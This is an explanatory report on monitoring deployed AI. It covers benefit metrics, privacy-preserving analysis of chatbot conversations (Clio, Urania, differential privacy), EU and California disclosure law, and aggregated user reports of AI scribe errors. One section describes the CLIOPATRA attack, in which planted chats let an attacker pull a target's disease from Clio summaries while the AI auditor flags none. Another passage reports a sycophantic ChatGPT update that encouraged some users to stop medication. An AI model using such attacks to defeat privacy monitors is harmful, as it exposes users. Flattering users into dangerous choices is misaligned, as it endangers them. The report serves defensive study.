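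An AI product may change before a trial of it ends. Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro during the Sierra Leone trial, so the result reflects both models. Keeping a small group without the tool can show whether the benefit lasts through such updates. Education trials should test pupils without AI, because a pupil who can solve problems only with the AI tutor hasn't learned the skill the school set out to teach.

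### Can gains for some offset harm to others?

An AI tool can help the people who choose it and harm others who did not. *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (Barshay, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which teachers used AI in their work. It saved them time, but their students found the classes less interesting, enjoyable and important, and the trial found that AI in teaching can undermine learning. A survey of teachers alone would have shown the benefit to them but missed the effects on students.

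Suppose a tutor raises the scores of 900 pupils by 0.3 SD and lowers those of 100 others by 0.5 SD. The average gain is 0.22 SD. A utilitarian would add up the gains and losses and keep the tutor if no better option existed. One argument for this is that almost every medicine and teaching method leaves somebody worse off, so a ban on all such trade-offs would rule out most of them. The philosopher John Rawls objected that adding up gains and losses treats separate people as if they were one person. The 100 pupils get nothing in return for their loss. Since the duty not to harm is usually stricter than the duty to benefit, a benefit does not automatically cancel out an equal harm.

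The objection is weaker when the same person bears the harm and receives the benefit, and has agreed to both, as with a drug that has side effects. When some people gain and others lose, the deployer should first try to prevent the losses. The school could switch the tutor off for the 100 pupils if it can identify them, or ask teachers to spend some of the time they save on pupils who fall behind. Before seeing the results, it should also decide which harms no average gain could justify. Small losses that remain may be acceptable, but the school should report them separately from the gains so that the people affected can dispute the decision.

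### A short set of benefit indicators

There are no agreed metrics for benefit yet, so the table below is only a proposal. It has the same form as the table of harms, but a monitor must calculate each share twice, once for people assigned to have the system and once for a comparison group without it. The benefit is the difference between the two shares. Both groups include people who never used the system.

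| Benefit | Numerator | Denominator | Data source | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better health | Patients whose treatment did not fail within a set time | All patients seen | Follow-up calls, medical records | Weeks to months |
| Better decisions | Decisions that reviewers judge correct without knowing who had the system | All decisions in a random sample | Case notes, expert review | Weeks |
| Learning | Pupils who reach a set standard in a test without AI | All pupils in the assigned classes | Supervised exams | Months |
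| Lasting skill | Pupils who still reach that standard a year later | The same pupils | Later exams without AI | A year or more |
| Solved problems | People who report that the problem they needed help with has been resolved | All people in a random sample with such a problem | Follow-up surveys | Weeks to months |
| Time for other people | Hours that staff spend directly with patients or pupils | All hours worked | Time records, observation | Weeks |

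A monitor should also calculate each indicator for the groups most likely to lose out. It should report usage beside the table, because usage can help explain why a benefit failed to appear. In the Kenyan trial, the indicator for better health would be 97.8 per cent with AI Consult and 98.0 per cent without it, a difference of −0.2 percentage points that is well within the range of chance.

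## How can use be monitored without exposing the users?

Providers and deployers can protect users' privacy by limiting what they record, read and release, but each limit can also make harm to users harder to notice.

### Five choices in designing a monitor

In practice, privacy by design means deciding what to log, how long to keep it, what to use it for, who may read it and what may leave the system. The table shows how a chatbot provider and a hospital with an X-ray tool might decide. The numbers are examples, not standards.

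| Choice | Hospital with an X-ray tool | Chatbot provider | What the monitor gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to log | The tool's answer, the later diagnosis and the patient's age group | Topic, language and signs of distress in a random sample of conversations | Answers to questions nobody thought of in advance |
| How long to keep it | Until a diagnosis confirms or refutes the answer | 30 days for text, two years for counts | Rechecking old cases with a better detector |
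| What to use it for | Checking the tool's safety and benefit | The same, and never advertising | Other research with the same data |
| Who may read it | Two named clinicians | A small safety team, with a log of every access | A second opinion from outsiders |
| What may leave | Counts for groups of at least 10 patients | Counts for groups of at least 50 users | Sight of harms to smaller groups |

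Deleting logs quickly protects users, since deleted data can't leak, but it can hide slow harms. If a diagnosis arrives three months after the X-ray and the hospital deletes its logs after one, it can never learn which of the AI's answers were wrong. A chatbot provider that wants to detect growing dependence has to follow the same users for months, but it doesn't have to keep what they wrote. It could store one yes-or-no value per user per week under a random code, recording whether a detector found signs of exclusive attachment. Even this record is sensitive if the provider can trace the code back to an account.

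Limits on how monitoring data is used matter because a list of users growing attached to a chatbot could help a safety team protect them or a marketing team keep them online. Lange recommends that developers separate the teams responsible for engagement from those whose design decisions affect users, and keep audit trails of the reasons for those decisions. Developers could use the same separation to decide who has access to monitoring data.

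### Keeping records inside each hospital

Hospitals can pool statistics without sharing patient records if each runs the same check on its own computers and sends a coordinator only the number of images checked and the number of errors found. This helps with small groups of patients, for whom a single hospital may take years to collect the 670 or so images needed to detect a fall in accuracy from 90 to 87 per cent. If 20 hospitals each check 34 images from such a group, they have 680 between them. If the errors add up to 88, accuracy is 87 per cent and the coordinator should raise an alarm. A typical hospital would have found four or five errors where it expected three or four, which could easily be chance.

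Even two numbers can expose someone. If a hospital reports that it checked one minority patient this month and found one error, anyone who knows who the patient was can tell that the tool got their X-ray wrong. Hospitals can prevent this by masking their figures. In a simple version, two hospitals agree on a secret random number, which one adds to its count and the other subtracts. The coordinator can't work out either hospital's count from its masked figure, but the total is still correct. However, because the coordinator can see only the total, a faulty scanner or a different definition of errors at one hospital would show up only as a slightly worse average.

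### How Clio summarises conversations

Conversations are harder to reduce to a few numbers, because a provider doesn't know in advance what people will talk about. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to study how people use its chatbot Claude without having staff read the conversations. Since August 2026 the company has called it Anthropic Insights. The system takes a random sample of conversations and processes it in five steps:

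1. A language model reads each conversation and records attributes, such as the language and the user's request. If somebody asks how to help their mother, who has stopped eating since she moved into a care home in Leeds, the model might write "advice on caring for an elderly parent". Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
2. A program converts each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and puts similar descriptions into the same group, or cluster.
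3. The system drops every cluster that has too few conversations or too few separate accounts. This minimum is its aggregation threshold.
4. A model reads a sample of the descriptions in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
5. Another model audits the summaries, and the system removes any cluster whose summary reveals private information.

Analysts see the titles, summaries and sizes of the clusters, which they can browse from broad subjects down to narrow ones. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that analyzing 100,000 conversations this way costs about $49, so even a small provider could afford to do it every week.

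Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 artificial chats that Claude wrote in 15 languages on 20 known subjects. Clio assigned 94 per cent to the right subject, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. Accuracy fell to 84 per cent on a second set of chats about concerning subjects, such as making illegal drugs. They attribute much of the fall to Claude's evasiveness about such material, which also lowered the quality of the artificial chats. But monitoring for harm depends on accuracy with these subjects.

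To test how well Clio protects privacy, an AI auditor checked a sample of 5,000 real conversations for private information at several stages of the process. About 10 per cent of the raw conversations contained it, as did 1.5 per cent of the descriptions from the first step and none of the final cluster summaries. In a separate check, the auditor rated 98 per cent of 1,237 examples correctly. These results are good evidence about ordinary use, but they do not show how well Clio protects privacy when someone is trying to make it leak private information.

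### What Clio misses

The results published in 2024 exclude business customers, so they do not cover hospitals or companies that build their own products on Claude. Clio analyses only what people type, so it cannot show whether anyone followed bad advice. It puts each conversation in a single cluster, although Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) estimates that about 10 per cent of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics. A remark about self-harm in a long conversation about homework could therefore go unrecorded. However, Tamkin and colleagues found that when a description left something out, it usually kept the more harmful request.

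Clusters are also a poor measure of how common a harm is. If researchers ask the system to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even when there is none. It also tends to exaggerate in its summaries, and may describe agreeing with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". Two runs on the same data produce different clusters. Anthropic therefore advises researchers to measure prevalence with fixed categories and to use clusters to see what each category contains.

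Anthropic (2026) reports that a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and that these errors are hard to catch because the privacy protections prevent anyone from reading the conversations. Three outside research groups that were given access to the system first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats that they could read. But people use WildChat more casually than Claude, and some questions that worked on WildChat didn't work on Claude's data.

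### How a minimum group size can hide a harm

Suppose that after an update, a chatbot with a million weekly users starts telling people with epilepsy that they can stop their medication abruptly, which can cause dangerous seizures. It gives this advice to 20 people in the first week. If the monitor reports only on groups of at least 50 people, it may leave these conversations out of its weekly report. It may instead group them with conversations from 4,000 other people who asked about medicines. They would then make up 0.5 per cent of the cluster, and the summary would be unlikely to mention them.

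Waiting for the group to reach 50 people may not help. If the advice reaches 20 new people every week and the monitor pools its data across weeks, the group passes 50 in the third week. By then, 60 people have received the advice. If the same 20 people keep asking, the group never reaches 50. Sampling makes the problem worse, because a monitor that analyses one conversation in ten will find about two of the 20 cases. The advice would have to reach about 500 people before the sample contained 50.

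The provider could lower the minimum to 10, but it would then also report on other small groups, such as a dozen employees of one firm who asked about its planned redundancies. Readers can also work out some small counts that the monitor hides. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70 per cent show low frustration and 29 per cent medium. Readers can work out that the remaining conversation showed high frustration, even if the report leaves that category blank.

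A better solution is to set different minimum group sizes for different readers. The public report might cover only groups of 50 or more, while a few authorised staff receive smaller counts for a short list of serious harms, such as dangerous medical advice. The provider has to write that list in advance, so this approach will still miss rare harms that nobody expected.

*How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* tells users that Anthropic uses a separate version of Clio for safety work, and that staff can link its results to individual accounts. Tamkin and colleagues add that this version has no minimum cluster size and no final audit. Only a small number of authorised staff may see its results, and the company doesn't ban anyone based on a cluster alone. In one case, the system revealed many accounts that were producing spam for search engines, though none of the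 individual conversations broke the rules.

The safety version can also reveal other detectors' mistakes. In one cluster of role-play on sensitive themes, Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged only 31 per cent of the conversations. They had also wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs, possibly because a CV contains so much personal information. These findings help protect users, but the results are no longer anonymous, so users' privacy depends on who has access to the results.

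### An attack on a copy of Clio

A minimum group size protects a person only if the other members of the group are genuine users. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested what happens when an attacker adds malicious chats to the data. The tests used a local copy of Anthropic's system, not the live one, and mixed artificial medical chats with 1,000 real ones from WildChat. The attacker knew the target's age, sex and one symptom, and wanted to learn from the published summaries which disease the target's chat mentioned.

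They ran the copy with four families of language models and attacked 100 targets with each. The attacker named a disease only when a summary appeared to reveal it.

| Models used in the copy | Targets for whom the attacker named a disease | Share of those answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65% | 98% |
| Llama | 20% | 100% |
| Gemma | 19% | 100% |
| Claude | 17% | 100% |

The often-quoted figure of 65 per cent is the worst of four results. Clio itself runs on Claude models. An attacker who guessed from the age, sex and symptom would have been right for 22 per cent of the targets. That is more than 17 per cent, but the attacker would not have known which guesses were right. An attacker with the summaries could be almost certain of every answer, which is much worse for the person concerned.

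The attack succeeded less often as the number of chats grew. In a further test with Claude models, an attacker who knew five symptoms succeeded against 26 per cent of targets among 1,000 chats, 8 per cent among 10,000 and 2 per cent among 100,000. Real studies use more data, so the risk to any one user is probably even lower. But Annamalai and colleagues point out that even a few disclosures that are certain count as a serious breach.

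When Annamalai and colleagues ran the final audit on 163 summaries from which the attacker had extracted a disease, it flagged none of them. More than half received the best possible privacy score. The auditing model's explanations cited the absence of names and places and described age, sex and symptoms as common facts, but together these facts can be enough to identify a person. This result is consistent with the auditor's 98 per cent accuracy in Anthropic's own test, because many of the private details in that test were more obvious, such as names and addresses.

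### Anthropic's audit and the dispute over it

Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem to Anthropic before publication. They say the company responded promptly, questioned how feasible the attack would be and acknowledged the general risk. It was considering better filters for sensitive content and tighter limits on access.

In August 2026, Anthropic published the clusters from the three outside research projects, along with the result of a privacy audit. A team at Imperial College London had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users from the clusters. It could not identify anyone, but it did link one cluster to a popular open-source software project because the summary had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic does not count this as a breach, since it exposed no person or organisation, but plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster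 substantially.

The audit assumed an outsider who works only from what Anthropic publishes. Anthropic also considered attackers who plant conversations, but judged the risk too small to matter. Such an attacker would not know when a study was collecting data or what question it was meant to answer, and the planted conversations would have to be picked in random sampling and pass human review.

Annamalai and colleagues reply that this does not rule out their attack. The outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design while it is running, and publishing the clusters gives attackers a reason to try. In their view, Clio now protects privacy mainly because it is hard to plant enough conversations, possibly millions, and they cite reports that malicious actors already use Claude on that scale. They argue that an audit is most informative when it assumes a stronger attacker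 than the most likely one.

Both findings can be true, because they concern different attackers. The audit is good evidence that people can't identify users just by reading the published clusters, but it didn't test planted chats. Sampling is a stronger defence than it appears from the dispute, because the attack can work only if the target's own conversation is in the sample too. If a study samples 1 per cent of conversations, a person who had one conversation about their illness has a 99 per cent chance of being left out, however many chats the attacker plants. With 20 such conversations, the chance falls to 82 per cent. Anthropic could settle much of the question by letting auditors plant chats in a real study and try to expose invented users.

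OpenAI sorts chats into predefined categories and publishes only results that cover at least 100 users, according to Annamalai and colleagues. They think this exposes users less than Clio's free-text summaries do, but they suspect that rare combinations of categories could still identify someone. They have not tested an attack on OpenAI's method.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Clio's protections work only as well as its models follow instructions. Differential privacy instead sets a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change what an analysis publishes. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, use the standard definition. A randomised procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one record, and for any set E of possible results,

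Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one conversation can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance δ. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. If ε is 0.1, the factor is 1.11, so the published result reveals almost nothing about whether a given conversation was in the data. If ε is 1, the factor is 2.7. The limit holds whatever an attacker already knows, even if they know every other conversation in the dataset.

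The usual way to achieve this is to add random noise to a count. Suppose the provider counts how many people received the dangerous advice about epilepsy medication, with one conversation per person, and the true number is 20. With ε = 1, the published figure will be within about 3 of the true number 95 per cent of the time, so the report would reveal a harm that would stay hidden if the provider published only groups of at least 50. With ε = 0.1, the margin grows to about 30, and readers could not tell 20 cases from none.

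Repeated monitoring weakens the guarantee because the values of ε add up. If the provider publishes such a count every week with ε = 1, someone whose conversations appear in all 52 weeks has a yearly ε of 52, which is too high for the formal limit to offer meaningful protection. A monitor therefore has to divide a fixed privacy budget among its reports, as it would divide a false-alarm rate among repeated tests.

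### How Urania applies it to conversations

Counting works only for harms that someone has already defined. Urania, which Liu and colleagues developed at Google, is designed to discover unexpected topics, as Clio does, but with a formal privacy guarantee. Like Clio, it uses a language model to summarise each conversation and converts the summary into numbers. It then finds cluster centres with a method that adds noise, so that no single conversation can move a centre much, and assigns each conversation to the nearest centre. It also adds noise to each cluster's size and skips clusters that appear too small.

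Urania differs mainly in how it describes a cluster. For each sampled conversation, a language model chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent. A second model then writes the cluster's description from these keywords alone. Because this model never receives the conversations, it cannot reveal anything about them beyond what the noisy counts reveal, even if it fails to follow its instructions.

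Urania's privacy protection greatly reduces the detail in its results. Liu and colleagues measured how many of the topics found by a simplified copy of Clio also appeared in Urania's results. The score was 0.907 with no noise, 0.723 at the weakest privacy setting and 0.078 at the strongest. At the strongest setting, the number of clusters also fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even that setting is fairly weak by the formal definition. Its separate privacy budgets add up to an ε of about 5, which allows the probability of a given result to change by a factor of about 148 when one record is added or removed.

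Urania's descriptions are also vaguer than those from the copy of Clio. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the copy of Clio filed the conversation under Russian language support, while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". An AI grader still preferred Urania's summaries 62 to 70 per cent of the time, but Liu and colleagues suspect that human judges would be more sensitive to the lost detail. That detail is essential for safety monitoring, because a cluster called "health questions" would not reveal that a chatbot was giving dangerous advice about epilepsy.

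Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on Urania. With ε = 25, between 15 and 51 per cent of the attacker's answers were right, depending on the models, compared with 100 per cent against the copy of Clio. With ε = 50, the range was 58 to 100 per cent. An ε of 25 gives almost no formal guarantee of privacy, so the noise and the fixed keywords protected users better than the guarantee alone would. Kairouz worked on both studies, which is some reason to want an independent test.

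Urania's guarantee covers each conversation separately, so a person who discusses the same illness in 30 conversations gets much less protection. Liu and colleagues leave a guarantee covering all of a user's conversations to future work. The provider also still has all the original conversations. Liu and colleagues suggest combining differential privacy with methods that leave the data where they are, as in the example of the 20 hospitals.

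For now, a provider might publish noisy counts of the harms it has already defined. It can use a system like Clio to look for unexpected harms, but should keep the summaries confidential until somebody has tested them against planted chats.

### May a provider choose not to know?

Lange argues that developers have a duty to look for patterns of harm. On this view, a provider that deletes every conversation immediately fails in that duty, even though it would have nothing to leak and could truthfully say that it knew of no harm.

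Users can benefit when a provider knows less about them. A telephone helpline, for example, may decide not to record calls so that people will speak freely, and few would accuse it of neglect. It can still supervise its staff and ask callers whether the conversation helped. A chatbot provider that deletes all text could likewise count signs of harm before deletion, ask volunteers to share their conversations, or test the chatbot with invented users.

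Another objection is that a duty to know has no natural limit, since closer observation always reveals more. Lange limits the duty to reasonable inquiry and asks providers to monitor users as a population, which does not require staff to read anyone's conversations. "Reasonable" is a vague standard, but comparing what a provider measures for different purposes makes it more definite. For example, a provider that tracks how long each user stays online can't plausibly claim that privacy prevents it from counting signs of distress.

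The argument therefore shows that a provider is wrong to leave itself no way to discover serious harm, but not that anyone must keep readable conversations when counts would be enough. It also affects business customers whose contracts forbid the provider to retain data. Lange holds that the duties fall on whoever controls the monitoring, so a hospital that signs such a contract for a patient chatbot should expect to do the monitoring itself.

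### Does monitoring deter people from seeking help?

The duty to know how AI systems are used has to be weighed against the chance that people will stop confiding in a chatbot if they believe somebody is watching. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that some users may find Clio invasive and lose trust in AI assistants, but they do not estimate how many.

Monitoring could lose its benefit if it deters even a small share of users. Suppose 10,000 people a month tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts and 2 per cent of them get a harmful reply. Monitoring helps the provider halve that rate, but it also deters 3 per cent of these people from using the chatbot. The number who get a harmful reply falls from 200 to 97. If a third of the 300 who stayed away would have been helped by the conversation, 100 people lose that help. The provider would see only the improvement in its figures, because people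 who stay away leave no conversations to analyse.

A provider can test whether monitoring deters users from raising sensitive subjects by checking whether fewer do so after it announces a change in monitoring. It could also show users differently worded but truthful notices and compare what they discuss afterwards. Monitoring in secret would avoid deterring people only until they found out, and it would deceive them in the meantime. Anthropic cites the risk to trust as a reason it described Clio publicly.

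The size of the effect probably depends on what users think will happen to them. A person may not mind being counted as a distressed user, but may say nothing if the same words could lead to a police visit or a call to their parents. This is a reason to keep counting separate from any system that sends alerts about individuals, and to tell users which of the two applies to them.

### Using sensitive data to find bias

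Privacy rules can also make it harder to detect unfairness. A hospital cannot discover that its X-ray tool misses pneumonia in 14 per cent of minority patients and 4 per cent of others unless it knows which patients belong to the minority. EU law gives extra protection to data about ethnicity, health, religion, political views, trade union membership and sexual orientation, among other things.

The EU's AI Act originally allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive personal data to check for bias, and only under six conditions, as *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new Article 4a, which would extend this exception to all providers and deployers and require only that the use of such data be "necessary" instead of "strictly necessary". Two EU data protection bodies recommended keeping the stricter test in January 2026,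 according to the National Law Review.

The final law combines the two positions. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that since 27 July 2026 the exception has covered providers and deployers of all AI systems and models, and that legislators restored the strict necessity requirement. Article 4a permits such checks but does not itself require them. The first condition in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act* allows an organisation to use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic data, would not suffice.

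The Commission's proposal kept the six conditions of the earlier rule. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns several of them into questions for an organisation to answer, such as whether it logs every access to the data, whether it has recorded why anonymous or synthetic data would not have been enough, and whether it deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

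The deletion rule fits a single check better than continuous monitoring. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that the law assumes an organisation will bring in sensitive data briefly, measure the bias and then delete the data, whereas AI agents need repeated checks. The X-ray tool needs them too, since a gap between groups can return after any update or change in patients.

A hospital could repeat a small check instead of keeping a permanent file of patients' ethnicity. To detect a gap as large as 4 per cent of pneumonia cases missed in one group and 14 per cent in another, it needs about 130 patients with confirmed pneumonia from each group. It doesn't need the ethnicity of everyone it has X-rayed. After each check, it could delete the individual records and keep only the totals, such as 18 missed cases among 130. It could still compare the gap from one check to the next, but it could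 no longer re-examine old cases by some other characteristic.

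## What should users be told, and how do their reports reveal harm?

Logs show what an AI system did, but often not what happened to people afterwards. Users and others affected can supply that information if they know enough to recognise a failure and have somewhere to report it.

### Four things a person must know

To report a harm, a person must know that AI was involved, what it was supposed to do, what a failure looks like and where to report one. For example, an AI scribe, a program that listens to a medical appointment and drafts the note, might write that a patient takes 50 milligrams of a drug when she said 15.

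When a patient tells her doctor that she takes a dose of 15, an AI scribe may write 50 in the note. If nobody has told her about the scribe, she will probably think the doctor misheard. The doctor corrects the note, but the hospital never learns that the scribe confuses fifteen with fifty, though it may have made the same mistake in many other notes. If she knows about the scribe but believes it also checks doses, she may trust the 50. If nobody has warned her that scribes get numbers wrong, she may look for spelling mistakes and miss the dose. And if she finds the error but has nowhere to report it, she may mention it to a receptionist, who has no reason to pass it on.

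These losses multiply. Suppose an AI scribe makes serious errors in 200 patients' notes. If 60 per cent of the patients know that AI drafted their note, half of those spot the error, and 40 per cent of those know where to report it, the hospital can receive at most 24 reports. Telling every patient that AI drafted their note would raise the maximum to 40. If everyone who spotted an error also saw a link for reporting it, the maximum would instead rise to 60.

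### What to disclose

The table lists seven disclosures, with an invented example for the scribe. The right-hand column shows which of the four main transparency articles in the EU's AI Act covers each one.

| Disclosure | What a patient might read | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| AI involvement | A program drafted this note and your doctor approved it | Article 50 if people deal with the AI directly, Article 26 if a high-risk system helps to decide about them |
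| Purpose and limits | It writes down what was said and does not check doses | Article 13, to the deployer only |
| Error rates for people like them | Serious errors occur in 2 notes in 100, and in 5 in 100 with an interpreter | Article 13 where appropriate, to the deployer only |
| What is recorded and who reads it | We delete the audio after 30 days, and two named staff can listen to it | None of the four, but the GDPR covers it |
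| Material changes | A new version has been in use since 1 March | Article 13 for changes planned in advance, to the deployer only |
| How to report or contest | Use the link below this note | Article 86 for an explanation of some decisions |
| What earlier reports led to | Patients reported 14 wrong doses, and the maker corrected the fault in May | None |

An average error rate can mislead patients in a group for which the model makes more errors. *Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025) recommends that developers measure a model's performance by subgroup before clinical use and state which patients it is unsuitable for. It also cites interviews in which clinicians regarded a certainty score as a kind of explanation. An AI scribe could similarly mark a dose that it transcribed from unclear audio, so the patient knows what to check.

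Patients often learn what a system records only from terms of service that are nearly incomprehensible, according to Seringa, Cordeiro and colleagues (2026) in *Ethical integration of patient-reported outcomes and digital biomarkers in AI healthcare models*. Their panel of 27 experts, mostly from Southern Europe, endorsed consent that patients can revise over time. The underlying review suggests letting patients choose when their data expire. The panel's agreement does not show that patients would understand or use such a scheme.

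The last disclosure in the table takes little extra work if the organisation already tracks its investigations. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes 107 comments that clinicians made about a scribe called Hyperscribe over about three months. The project team linked each comment to an investigation and sorted the outcomes into six categories. In some cases engineers changed the software, and in others the team explained that the scribe was working as designed. Some problems needed longer research, such as the mixing of data from different patients, which had no clear cause. Publishing how many reports ended in each category would let users judge whether reporting is worth their time.

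### What the law requires, and from when

Only Article 50 of the four articles is now fully in effect. It has applied since 2 August 2026, whether or not a system counts as high-risk, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. Providers must design their systems so that anyone interacting directly with one knows it is AI, unless that is obvious. Hogan Lovells' *The European Commission issues draft guidelines on the transparency requirements* adds that the notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. Providers must also mark generated content in a machine-readable way. CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements* lists the deployer's duties, which include telling people about deepfakes and about systems that recognise their emotions.

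The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, gave providers until 2 December 2026 to mark generated content if their systems were already on the market. In the same month, the European Commission approved the content of its guidance on Article 50 of the Act, the *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The guidelines apply only after formal adoption in all EU languages, but the Article 50 duties do not depend on that adoption.

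Article 50 of the EU AI Act probably does not require a hospital to tell patients about an AI scribe, because the scribe writes notes for the doctor and doesn't talk with the patient, and the hospital doesn't publish the notes. The GDPR requires the hospital to tell patients that it is recording their data, but a patient could know this and still assume that a person wrote the note.

Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to describe each system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups in its instructions for use. These instructions inform the deployer, according to the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them in certain listed areas, such as hiring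 and education. Employers must also tell workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace. The July amendment did not change the wording of either article but postponed both to 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system in most of the areas the Act lists and the decision significantly harms them. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that the right also covers decisions in which a human took part, and that the deployer must give the explanation, using information from the provider.

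The amendment did not postpone Article 86, so the article has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But a rejected job applicant may find it hard to use, because the rules that define high-risk systems and the provider's duty to supply the information do not apply until December 2027. Systems on the market before that date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. On a plain reading, the right will have little force for at least another year.

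California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots, meaning chatbots that can meet a user's social needs. Operators must tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must say that the user is talking to AI and, by default, repeat this at least every three hours with a reminder to take a break. Operators must also warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors, and publish their protocols for handling suicidal thoughts.

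Few teenagers will see SB 243's three-hour reminder if they use companion chatbots as they use ChatGPT, since OpenAI reports that fewer than 2 per cent of teenagers use ChatGPT for three hours without a break. The law also does not require operators to tell users how often the chatbot fails.

### Do disclosures change what people do?

Disclosing the use of AI can reduce trust in those who disclose it. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which participants judged professors, analysts, investment funds and others. Participants had less trust in those who disclosed that they had used AI than in those who did not, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Trust fell further when somebody else exposed the use of AI. An organisation that expects to escape exposure therefore has a reason to stay silent, which is an argument for making disclosure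 compulsory.

In medicine, disclosing that AI wrote a message may reduce satisfaction only slightly. Cavalier and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, asked more than 1,400 members of a US patient panel to rate replies to medical questions. The panel members preferred the AI drafts on average, and were only slightly less satisfied when told that AI was the author.

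Telling people that AI wrote a message does not always make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy. They labeled each argument as written by an AI model or by a human expert, or left it unlabeled. Nearly all participants believed the label they saw, but the labels did not significantly affect how much the arguments changed their views or how accurate they judged the arguments to be.

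Telling users more can make them worse at rejecting errors. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people AI answers to factual questions. People relied more on answers that came with an explanation, whether the answers were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when these came with sources or when the explanation was inconsistent.

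A general notice about AI therefore seems to barely help people catch errors, while information they can check helps more. Practical advice may help too, since the students in Chile did better in exams after receiving e-mails on how to use a chatbot as a tutor. None of these experiments measured whether a notice leads people to report more harm, which is the most important question for monitoring. A hospital could test this by adding a warning about common scribe errors to a random half of its notes and comparing how many confirmed errors patients report in each half.

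### How individual reports become evidence

A single report seldom shows whether a fault is a one-off or a pattern. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, a proposal first published in 2025, set out a way of combining reports about one AI system. It has four steps:

1. An administrator decides which system the reports concern and who may submit them. For a scribe, these could be doctors alone or doctors and patients.
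2. People report specific experiences. A doctor might send the scribe's draft, the corrected text and a sentence about what went wrong.
3. The administrator combines the reports as they arrive and looks for patterns in the system's behaviour.
4. If the pattern meets a set condition, the administrator acts. A provider could withdraw an update, a hospital could restrict how staff use the tool, and a charity could publish the findings or prepare a lawsuit.

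Dai and colleagues know of no such mechanism in mainstream use for AI. AI incident databases mostly collect news stories about many systems. Anthropic's Clio samples conversations whether or not anyone thought something had gone wrong.

The proposal draws on an episode from April 2025, when an update made ChatGPT so agreeable that it encouraged some users to stop taking their medication. Complaints spread on social media, and OpenAI withdrew the update after about a week. Dai and colleagues point out that this fault was unusually easy to publicise, because it affected almost everyone and produced funny or shocking screenshots. Users also described, mostly in individual stories on Reddit, delusions that had developed over weeks of conversation. That problem was harder to fix, and OpenAI did not publish figures on possible psychosis or mania until October. A fault that affects only patients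 with interpreters might never attract such attention.

Collecting reports achieves little if nobody combines them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint about a bank to that bank, which must reply to the customer, but this process is not designed to find patterns. Staff at VAERS, the US vaccine reporting system, instead look for side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine, and they have discovered several this way.

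Choosing an administrator involves a trade-off. A provider knows when it changed the system and can repair it, but it can also ignore or hide the findings. An outside group can apply pressure, but it usually cannot see how many people use the system, and its funding may run out. A hospital falls in between, since it knows its own patients and can press the vendor for changes.

### What doctors' comments revealed about AI scribes

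One large US hospital system has tried part of this approach. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines comments that doctors typed into a scribe app made by Abridge. The data covered 50,123 appointments with 470 doctors between June 2024 and October 2025. Doctors commented on 467 of the appointments, or 0.93 per cent.

The researchers used software to group comments with similar meanings. They removed 77 comments from groups unrelated to safety, such as feature requests, and grouped the remaining 390 again. The second round mattered because the software had treated 148 comments as noise in the first, although some of them clearly described safety problems.

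The largest group, 72 comments, concerned medication, including misspelled names, wrong doses and vague instructions for reducing a dose. Another 59 were about parts of discussions that the scribe had left out, such as the risks and benefits of surgery. In 37 comments, the problem was that the scribe had confused who said what or who was present. Doctors also reported that it recorded conditions the patient did not have.

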